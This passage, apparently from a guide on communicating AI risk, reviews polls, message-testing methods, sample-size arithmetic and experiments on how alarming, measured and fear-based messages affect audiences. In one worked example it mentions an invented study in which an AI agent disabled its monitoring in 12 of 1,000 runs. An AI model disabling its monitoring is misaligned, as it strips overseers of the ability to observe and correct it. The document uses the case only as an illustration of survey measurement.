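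AI may score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. No harm could be more deadly or catastrophic than extinction, and most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, found that people rated AI the least familiar and most uncertain of the digital hazards they were shown. In US surveys from 2024 and 2025, described in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, the strongest concern about AI science was unintended consequences. But the ratings probably depend on what people picture. Someone thinking of a chatbot they use every morning may rate AI as more familiar and voluntary than someone thinking of an uncontrolled agent on the internet.

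Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) later collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI, for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. Dread again emerged as a clear dimension, but unknown risk did not form a separate one. Ratings of how new or unknown a hazard seemed were often linked at least as closely to dread as to unknown risk. Making a danger sound more mysterious may therefore also increase people's dread of it.

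*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. This doesn't show the experts are right, because people who find a technology useful tend to judge it safer, and experts may do the same.

A writer can address readers' dread of an AI system by explaining who can stop it and how. If nobody can reliably stop it, the writer should say so. To address readers' sense that the risk is unknown, the writer can separate what researchers have established from what they haven't. Sensational accounts often leave this information out, which makes the danger seem both uncontrollable and mysterious.

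### What the 2026 polls asked

Published polls can replace part of the survey step if the communicator reads the questions as well as the results. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University. All three surveyed US adults.

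| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Equal or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Effect on you personally over 20 years | 31% | 23% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in your daily life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or more good to society | 39% | 9% | 52% |

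In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% said AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% in Gallup's, but Gallup also let people answer that it does equal amounts of each, and about half of them did. Among those who took a side, the share choosing harm was higher in Gallup's poll (39 ÷ 48, or 81%) than in Quinnipiac's (55 ÷ 89, or 62%). Gallup also asked about society, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. A headline that "most Americans think AI does more harm than good" would fit Quinnipiac's result but contradict Gallup's.

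Pew's respondents expected AI to have worse effects on society than on their own lives. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Readers may therefore agree with a message about unemployment without thinking that it applies to them.

Comparisons over time are safer when the pollster has asked the same question each time, but the choice of starting year still matters. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good from AI was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Someone who starts the graph in 2025 can report a surge, even though the share had only returned to about its 2023 level.

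The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, held between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% of voters called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The headline misdescribes these voters. They said that extinction was likely, which is stronger than saying that AI "could" end humanity. Leaving AI out of their top two issues also doesn't mean they don't care about it, since someone might rank it third, behind rent and healthcare. In Quinnipiac's poll, which asked about concern directly, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

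The Argument's staff suggested that the danger seems theoretical to people until it affects their own lives. That is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it. They also do not show what voters understood by "likely" or how they imagined extinction happening, which open interviews could explore. Pew, Quinnipiac and The Argument polled before the Medicare breach became public in September and before Anthropic announced its delay in November, so opinion may have changed since.

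### Why experienced communicators still need to test

Long experience may not help a press officer predict which draft will work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked staff of campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, as well as members of the public, to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reported that neither group did much better than chance.

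Expertise sometimes helps people predict a message's effects. *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 people to forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects.

General theories of persuasion are not much help either. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments on 617 political advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked better than others, by small but useful margins, but common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which ones. All this research concerns persuasion rather than explaining risks, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom argue that experts have poor intuitions about explaining risks too, because they forget what it was like to be a beginner.

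### Designing the test

Think-aloud sessions will catch the worst problems in a draft. Finding out what it does to readers takes an experiment.

Suppose the campaign group has written a new leaflet on loss of control. A computer randomly assigns each participant to read the new leaflet, the group's current leaflet or a text of similar length on an unrelated topic, so the three sets of readers differ only by chance before they read. If participants could choose, people already worried about AI might pick the new leaflet, which would then seem to have caused their worry. Comparing the new leaflet with the unrelated text shows whether it has any effect, and comparing it with the current leaflet shows whether it is an improvement.

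The questions afterwards matter as much as the design. If the group measures only concern, a sensational leaflet may look like the best one. A fuller questionnaire would cover:

- comprehension: what the text said, for example whether OpenAI had ruled out access to patient records or had only found no evidence of it;
- accuracy of belief: what the reader now thinks is true, including how sure researchers are;
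- trust in the organisation that wrote the text;
- intended action, such as writing to a representative or changing a password;
- concern, about the harm in the text and about other AI harms.

The last item needs both parts because attention to one danger might reduce attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 and found that apocalyptic warnings did not make people less alert to AI's present harms.

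Researchers should measure how far each reader's answer is from the truth, because a good text should calm people who overestimate a danger and worry those who underestimate it. These changes can cancel out in an average. In the invented study, an agent disabled its monitoring in 12 of 1,000 runs. If half the participants guess 24 before reading about it and half guess zero, the average guess is 12. If everyone answers 12 afterwards, the average is unchanged, even though each reader's error has fallen from 12 to zero. For questions without a known answer, such as the probability of extinction, researchers can ask whether readers understood that experts disagree.

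A second questionnaire some weeks later shows whether a change in opinion lasted. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used one in an experiment on university fees for undocumented immigrants. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, watch a persuasive video or watch an unrelated one. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot shifted opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale at first and 0.21 points five weeks later. The persuasive video had almost the same effect, which faded just as much. A campaign that measures its results only on the day may therefore overestimate its lasting effect.

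### What MaxDiff can and cannot show

Campaigns often have twenty or thirty possible messages, too many to test each one in its own experiment. MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference", is a quick way to rank them. Each participant sees a few messages, perhaps four, at a time and picks the most and the least compelling, then repeats this with other sets. A simple score for each message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 200 times, with 90 picks as most compelling and 20 as least, scores (90 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.35.

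Making people choose between messages avoids a common problem with ratings, where a polite participant may give everything four out of five. But the scores are only relative, so some message will always come top, even if all thirty are useless or leave readers with false beliefs. Participants also report what they find compelling after seeing several messages side by side, whereas the public usually sees one message and may ignore it. The method has no control group and doesn't measure beliefs before and after, so it cannot show that any message changed anyone's mind.

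Researchers disagree about how closely a message's perceived effectiveness is related to its actual effectiveness. Chen and colleagues write that the two are rarely correlated. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes them as often positively associated, but adds that liking a message more does not necessarily change attitudes.

In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, researchers asked people early in the COVID-19 pandemic to rate many short messages, then used the ratings to choose four to test in experiments. All four made people more willing to follow health advice than seeing no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. A campaign would probably have gained little by replacing the standard message with one of them.

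MaxDiff is still useful for cutting a list of thirty messages to three, once the writer has removed any that go beyond the evidence. The writer then needs to test those three in a proper experiment.

### How many people a test needs

It takes more people to tell a smaller effect apart from chance. Researchers usually express effect size as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers on a concern scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the new leaflet raises the average by 0.3 points, d is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2.

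As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In a normal distribution, these conventions correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number per group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d².

| Effect size (d) | People per group | Total for three groups |
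|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. This matters most when comparing two reasonable texts, because the difference between a new leaflet and a decent old one is likely to be smaller than that between a leaflet and nothing. About a third of Chen and colleagues' participants did not complete the survey five weeks later. At that rate, a team would need to start with about 600 people per group to finish with 400.

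A small charity may have only 100 volunteers to test a leaflet on. If it splits them into two groups of 50, it can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.57 or more, and a leaflet is unlikely to have an effect that large. The charity would learn very little from finding no difference, and any large difference it found would probably be exaggerated. It would do better to ask a dozen of the volunteers to read the draft aloud and say what they think it means.

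## What alarming and measured messages about AI did to audiences in experiments

Several research teams have tested headlines, articles and videos about AI on large groups of people. Alarming material usually made people rate the danger higher, at least for the next few minutes. Researchers know much less about what else it did, such as whether people trusted the source less or ended up with more accurate beliefs.

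### How far people's estimates move

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, showed 500 American and Dutch adults a published article or video about the dangers of AI, such as a Washington Post opinion piece on human extinction or a video billed as Elon Musk's last warning. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles, according to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*.

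The study had no comparison group, though. Everyone saw alarming material and answered the same question twice in one sitting, so some people may have raised their answer because they could tell what the researchers hoped to find.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a much smaller rise in an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (their "p(doom)"), read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

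One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The organisers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated the dummy the third most compelling argument, although eight of the ten real arguments did more to raise people's estimates. A MaxDiff test also relies on what people find compelling, so it could have ranked the dummy highly too.

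The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. The argument was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%. One reader of the results suggested that this figure lowered people's estimates, which is plausible because half of the participants had started at 11% or more and would have found 5% reassuring.

The answer format also changed the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with a slider changed their answers far more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Two of the buttons covered probabilities below 5%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

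In some of the smaller rounds, where the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. Forty people is a very small sample, and the organisers compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments. But the reversal was large enough to matter to anyone writing a measured message, which will often include the other side.

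A campaigner who only wants to raise concern therefore has a motive to omit the counterarguments. The poll doesn't show that omitting them would leave people better informed. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell whether a lower estimate is more accurate, but someone who has read an argument and the main objections to it at least knows more about the debate.

The effect may also depend on whether anyone answers objections. At a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After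 a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People new to the subject changed their estimates most.

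| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who moved down were two people, so the last row is weak evidence. The pattern in the other rows is clearer, and it makes sense that people who had already heard the arguments would learn less from hearing them again.

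These results are weak evidence about the wider public. People had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and 57% of those in the analysis already put the risk at 40% or more. The analysis excludes about half of the 180 attendees because they did not complete both surveys or the researchers could not match their answers. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. One of the paper's two authors was the speaker, and the other ran the conversation.

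The choice of average also affects how large the change looks. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so a press officer could truthfully write that the typical estimate jumped from about 50% to about 70%. But the mean rose by only six points, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the range they started in.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that people left with a greater sense of clarity. The extra confidence is not evidence of better judgement, because an hour with a persuasive speaker who was wrong could have the same effect.

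### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, and that this suits the companies that sell it. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024, so the results describe audiences of two and a half years ago.

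Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. The experiments therefore did not test sensational wording, which might have had different effects.

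Afterwards, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Reading about existential risk raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The evidence for a rise was weaker on a ten-point scale.

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how much those ratings differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi measured each rating in the first or second experiment and again in the third, the largest.

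| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because that many tests will produce some striking results by chance, they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). A result that close shouldn't be ignored, but the small rise in the third experiment deserves more weight, because that experiment had 4,800 participants, compared with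 3,000 in the second, and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category.

Of the upward changes, only the +0.18 clearly remained significant after the adjustment. The safest reading is that headlines about extinction did little to change people's views of immediate harms in either direction. The claim in the paper's title that such narratives "do not distract" is stronger than its conclusion that there was no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

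Critics could also reply that the experiments tested only part of their argument. A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between them. Money and official attention may therefore shift towards extinction even if the public's worries do not. Hoes and Gilardi mention the fear that resources will go to the wrong problems, but an experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether they will.

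Even people who had just read about extinction worried more about AI's immediate harms than its existential ones. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms more likely. A writer who has good reason to discuss extinction therefore need not avoid it for fear of making readers complacent about immediate harms such as fraud.

### Human-like wording

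The advice against human-like wording rests on the assumption that it misleads readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether such wording changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems, which pick films or products.

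For each topic, the researchers wrote two passages with the same content, one human-like and one plain. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension quiz, which left 815 people.

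Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace human workers. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on how well AI would do a teacher's job.

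Of the 815 people, 97 read neither version. They instead read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, a set of unedited excerpts on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt suggested that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, not how much they changed, so these figures don't show that the packet had an enormous effect.

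There was evidence that the Doomsday readers changed little or not at all in whether they blamed users or developers, or in their overall view of AI replacing people. It was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI changed, even though the packet was about catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues measured those views with different statements before and after the reading, which may have obscured any change.

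The researchers included this group to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. Its text differed from the other groups' texts in content as well as wording, and the researchers compared its members only with their own earlier answers. So the result shows that frightening content can change some views, but not that the frightening wording caused the change.

Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. The Doomsday readers used more human-like language the second time. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the reported Bayes factor is 2.671, slightly lower than one it calls weak elsewhere. The finding is suggestive at most until someone repeats the test.

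These results weaken the claim that a few human-like verbs will distort a reader's opinion of AI. The researchers altered phrases such as "think" and "make decisions" in neutral explanatory articles and kept the underlying content the same. The results therefore don't justify inventing motives, as in "The AI is biding its time", which adds a claim about intentions that may be false. Hou and colleagues also point out that a small effect could build up over years of reading, or matter when the audience is very large.

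A German experiment did find an effect of wording, but on a different outcome, trust in the AI. In August 2025, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, varied whether the article stressed progress or risk, and whether it described the chatbot as empathetic and warm, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Among people who read the risk version, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. The human-like description raised it by 0.28 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The machine-like description did not have this benefit in the progress version.

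The two sets of results are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the verbs but kept the meaning, whereas "precise" and "objective" add new, favorable claims about the chatbot. Writers who want to avoid exaggeration should probably worry more about such unsupported praise than about whether to say a model "decides" or "produces" an answer.

### Stories of single victims

People often respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to a large number, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. An experiment with 1,794 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia tested whether it applies to AI. The researchers wrote short stories about dangers including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.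 The researchers used ChatGPT for the first drafts, then edited them for consistency.

Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story. Every story increased concern, but those about individual victims increased it significantly more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but not how vivid each reader found them.

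The only outcome was concern. A story about one victim shows that a harm can happen and what it is like, but not how often it happens. Someone who reads about a pensioner losing her savings to a voice-cloning scam may understand the harm better but have a less accurate sense of how common it is. The obvious remedy is to print the best available figure beside the story. Where there is no reliable figure, as with many AI scams, the writer should say so.

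Existential risk is harder to present in this way because it has no victims yet. The most compelling story in the experiment was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on news reports. A campaigner could conclude that invented victims work best, and could then easily make a possible harm sound probable.

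A detailed scenario may feel more believable than a vague one, although each added event makes the whole story less probable. Suppose a story depends on five events, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A scenario can still be a good way to explain how a disaster might unfold, as long as the writer labels it as invented and doesn't present it as a forecast. The researchers took no position on whether raising concern was good, and warned that vividness can go too far, perhaps as the television series *Chernobyl* did for nuclear power.

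### What alarm does to trust

Concern is a poor measure of success if people come to distrust the source or lose faith in science generally. An experiment in May 2024 examined this with about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article on AI's benefits in areas such as health care and education, another read a parallel article on the risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the risk article made expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, and the benefits article made them 0.40 points more positive.

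The risk article also lowered what the researchers called trust in science by 0.22 points, while the benefits article had no significant effect on it. The name is slightly misleading, because the question was whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, and a person might choose the second answer while trusting scientists completely. But the result suggests that a warning about one technology can affect how people see others.

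Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, studied trust in journalism. In June 2023, 658 people in the Netherlands read one of six articles in the style of a well-known Dutch news site. Five were about AI that generates text and images and its potential for spreading disinformation. One of these was neutral, and the other four framed the same content differently. One was alarmist, one emphasised what society could lose, one emphasised what it could gain, and a "relativising" one presented both threats and opportunities but played the threats down. The sixth article, read by the control group, was about older workers.

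Frightening articles lowered trust in journalism, although the researchers had expected them to send people back to professional journalism because journalists check their facts. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.44 points lower than in the control group after the alarmist article and 0.35 points lower after the one about losses. The standard deviation was 1.20, so the effect sizes (d) were about 0.37 and 0.29. Trust after the other articles about AI did not differ significantly from trust in the control group.

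Dobber and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the five AI articles with one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the alarmist article did more damage than the relativising one. One article can differ significantly from the control while another does not, even when the difference between the two articles is small enough to be chance. With about 109 people per group, the rule of thumb for sample sizes suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.38 or more.

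The frightening articles did not make people less sure which news pictures were real, and did not affect how much journalism they intended to read. Dobber and colleagues suspect that readers became wary of all information, including journalists' work. A reporter covering AI disinformation could try to prevent this by explaining how newsrooms check pictures, though this experiment did not test that.

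Exaggeration had less effect on the reputation of scientists. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans watched one of ten videos about AI in self-driving cars or finance, with neutral, low or high levels of hype. The level of hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious afterwards rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible. The anxiety may have lowered their trust, but the researchers could not assign people to feel anxious, so these viewers may have been more distrustful to begin with.

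Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, found a similar tension between fear and credibility in a message about existential risk. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans that compared a control group with people who read a frightening article, a hopeful one or one that moved from fear to hope. All three articles explained how misuse or loss of control of powerful AI might cause a catastrophe. The frightening one covered only the risks, while the hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them.

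The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. But readers found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatically generated summary beneath Johanna's post omitted that qualification and stated that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

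Johanna lists the study's weaknesses, including too many tests without firm hypotheses and some confusion in the statistics. The study also used only one article of each kind, so if readers found the hopeful article more credible, the reason might be its tone, its information about safety measures, or simply better writing.

### Alarming and measured versions of the same facts

None of these studies makes the full comparison that someone deciding how to word a warning would want. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either an alarming version or a measured version with the same facts, then check both what they believed and whom they trusted.

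| Study | What differed between groups | Same underlying facts? | Trust or credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of the headlines | No | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues, main groups | Human-like or plain wording | Yes, within each subject | Not measured |
| Victim stories | One victim or statistics | Same danger, different details | Not measured |
| Dobber and colleagues | Alarmist, loss, gain and relativising frames | Yes | Trust in journalism |
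| Johanna | Fear, hope or both | No | Credibility of the article |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, as there was one group | Not applicable | Not measured |

Dobber and colleagues come closest to comparing alarming and measured messages, because they kept the content the same and tested both an alarmist and a calmer version. But their calmer version played down the threat, whereas a measured article can describe a grave danger accurately and still be very worrying. Their study was also about disinformation, and readers might respond differently to an article about losing control of AI.

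None of the studies measured whether an alarming or a measured text left people with more accurate beliefs about AI. Hou and colleagues gave their readers a quiz, but used it only to exclude people who had not read carefully. The false beliefs that Hoes and Gilardi asked about were unrelated to AI. Most of the other studies looked for greater concern or higher probability estimates.

An alarming text that raised concern would be hard to criticise if it left readers with accurate beliefs, but it would be sensational if they were concerned because they had missed the word "simulated", even if it did well in a campaign's own tests.

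There is little evidence about action either. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to look for more information and to discuss AI risks within six months, but nobody checked whether they did. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. The experiments are consistent with that view, since people can come to see a danger as greater without acting on it.

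These results also don't show how long a change lasts. In the chatbot experiment on university fees, about 58% of the effect remained after five weeks. If the 6.8-point rise Georgiadis measured faded at the same rate, about four points would remain after five weeks. This is only an illustration, because the effect may fade faster for views on AI, or the next alarming headline may renew it. Dobber and colleagues recommend questioning the same people again later, which would also show whether their trust in journalism recovers.

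## Deciding how much fear a message should carry

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, lead people to act. They have mostly tested warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Their experiments suggest that a writer gains little by making a moderately frightening warning more frightening, and may gain more by explaining what readers can do.

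### How people respond to a threat

The most widely used explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, people who receive a warning first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). Someone who thinks the harm is minor, or will only happen to other people, loses interest at this point.

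Anyone who is still worried then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be sure that quitting lowers the risk of cancer and equally sure that they would fail to quit.

People who think they can do something useful try to control the danger, usually by following the advice, while those who think they can't try to control their fear instead by distancing themselves from the risk or denying it, as ORAU describes in its short guide, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had already found in 1953 that anxious people may stop paying attention, turn against the communicator or play down the threat.

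Suppose a newspaper reports that criminals are imitating people's voices to ask their relatives for money, and advises readers to hang up and ring the relative on a number they already have. Most readers can do that and see why it would work. An article about losing control of advanced AI seldom offers advice like this, so a frightened reader may find it easier to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

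The model is plausible but easy to abuse. If a message fails, the model's defenders can always say that the audience must have had low efficacy, but that explanation is only convincing if somebody measured efficacy.

### What fifty years of experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group that saw a frightening message with those of a group that saw a less frightening message or none.

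| Messages | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

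An effect of 0.29 is modest. If answers follow a normal distribution, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The figure is about 62% when the message includes an efficacy statement and about 56% when it doesn't.

In the last row of the table, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit or harm. There is therefore no good evidence that, once a message has made a danger clear, a more lurid version would persuade more people.

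Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. Some theorists had predicted that a frightening message without an efficacy statement would do harm, but on average such messages still worked, only less well. Dozens of individual samples did show effects in the wrong direction, though many of these could be due to chance. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

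The claim also became slightly stronger when it was publicized. The paper's abstract refers to "no identified circumstances" of backfire, meaning that the researchers had found none. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) quotes Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, as saying that there are no "identifiable" ones, which could suggest that nobody will ever find any.

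The advantage of efficacy statements is less certain than the table suggests, because messages that included them may have differed in other ways. Experiments that vary only the efficacy statement are better evidence. In one of the larger experiments, by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, antismoking messages had no effect on people's intentions when they offered little efficacy (d = −0.01) and a large effect when they offered more (d = 0.81).

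Gerjo Kok and colleagues dispute that fear works without efficacy. They argue that a threat changes behaviour only in people with high self-efficacy, a view that drew many critical replies, as *Change of risk behaviour in young people* recounts. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because a leaflet without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already know what to do, such as fasten a seat belt. Few people know what to do about advanced AI, so omitting the statement there probably weakens the message more.

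There are other reasons for caution in applying these results to AI. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Most of the health messages recommended an action that would protect the person who took it. Writing to a politician about AI gives a voter almost no personal protection, because the letter's effect depends on what thousands of other people do.

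### Why the choice of outcome matters

Whether a frightening message counts as a success can depend on what researchers measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

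One of the 11 was an illustrated "doom and gloom" text, which told people whose main worries were polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Afterwards, participants rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers from a list, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page.

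The doom message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11 approaches. But people who read it planted fewer trees than people who read a page of Dickens, and it reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

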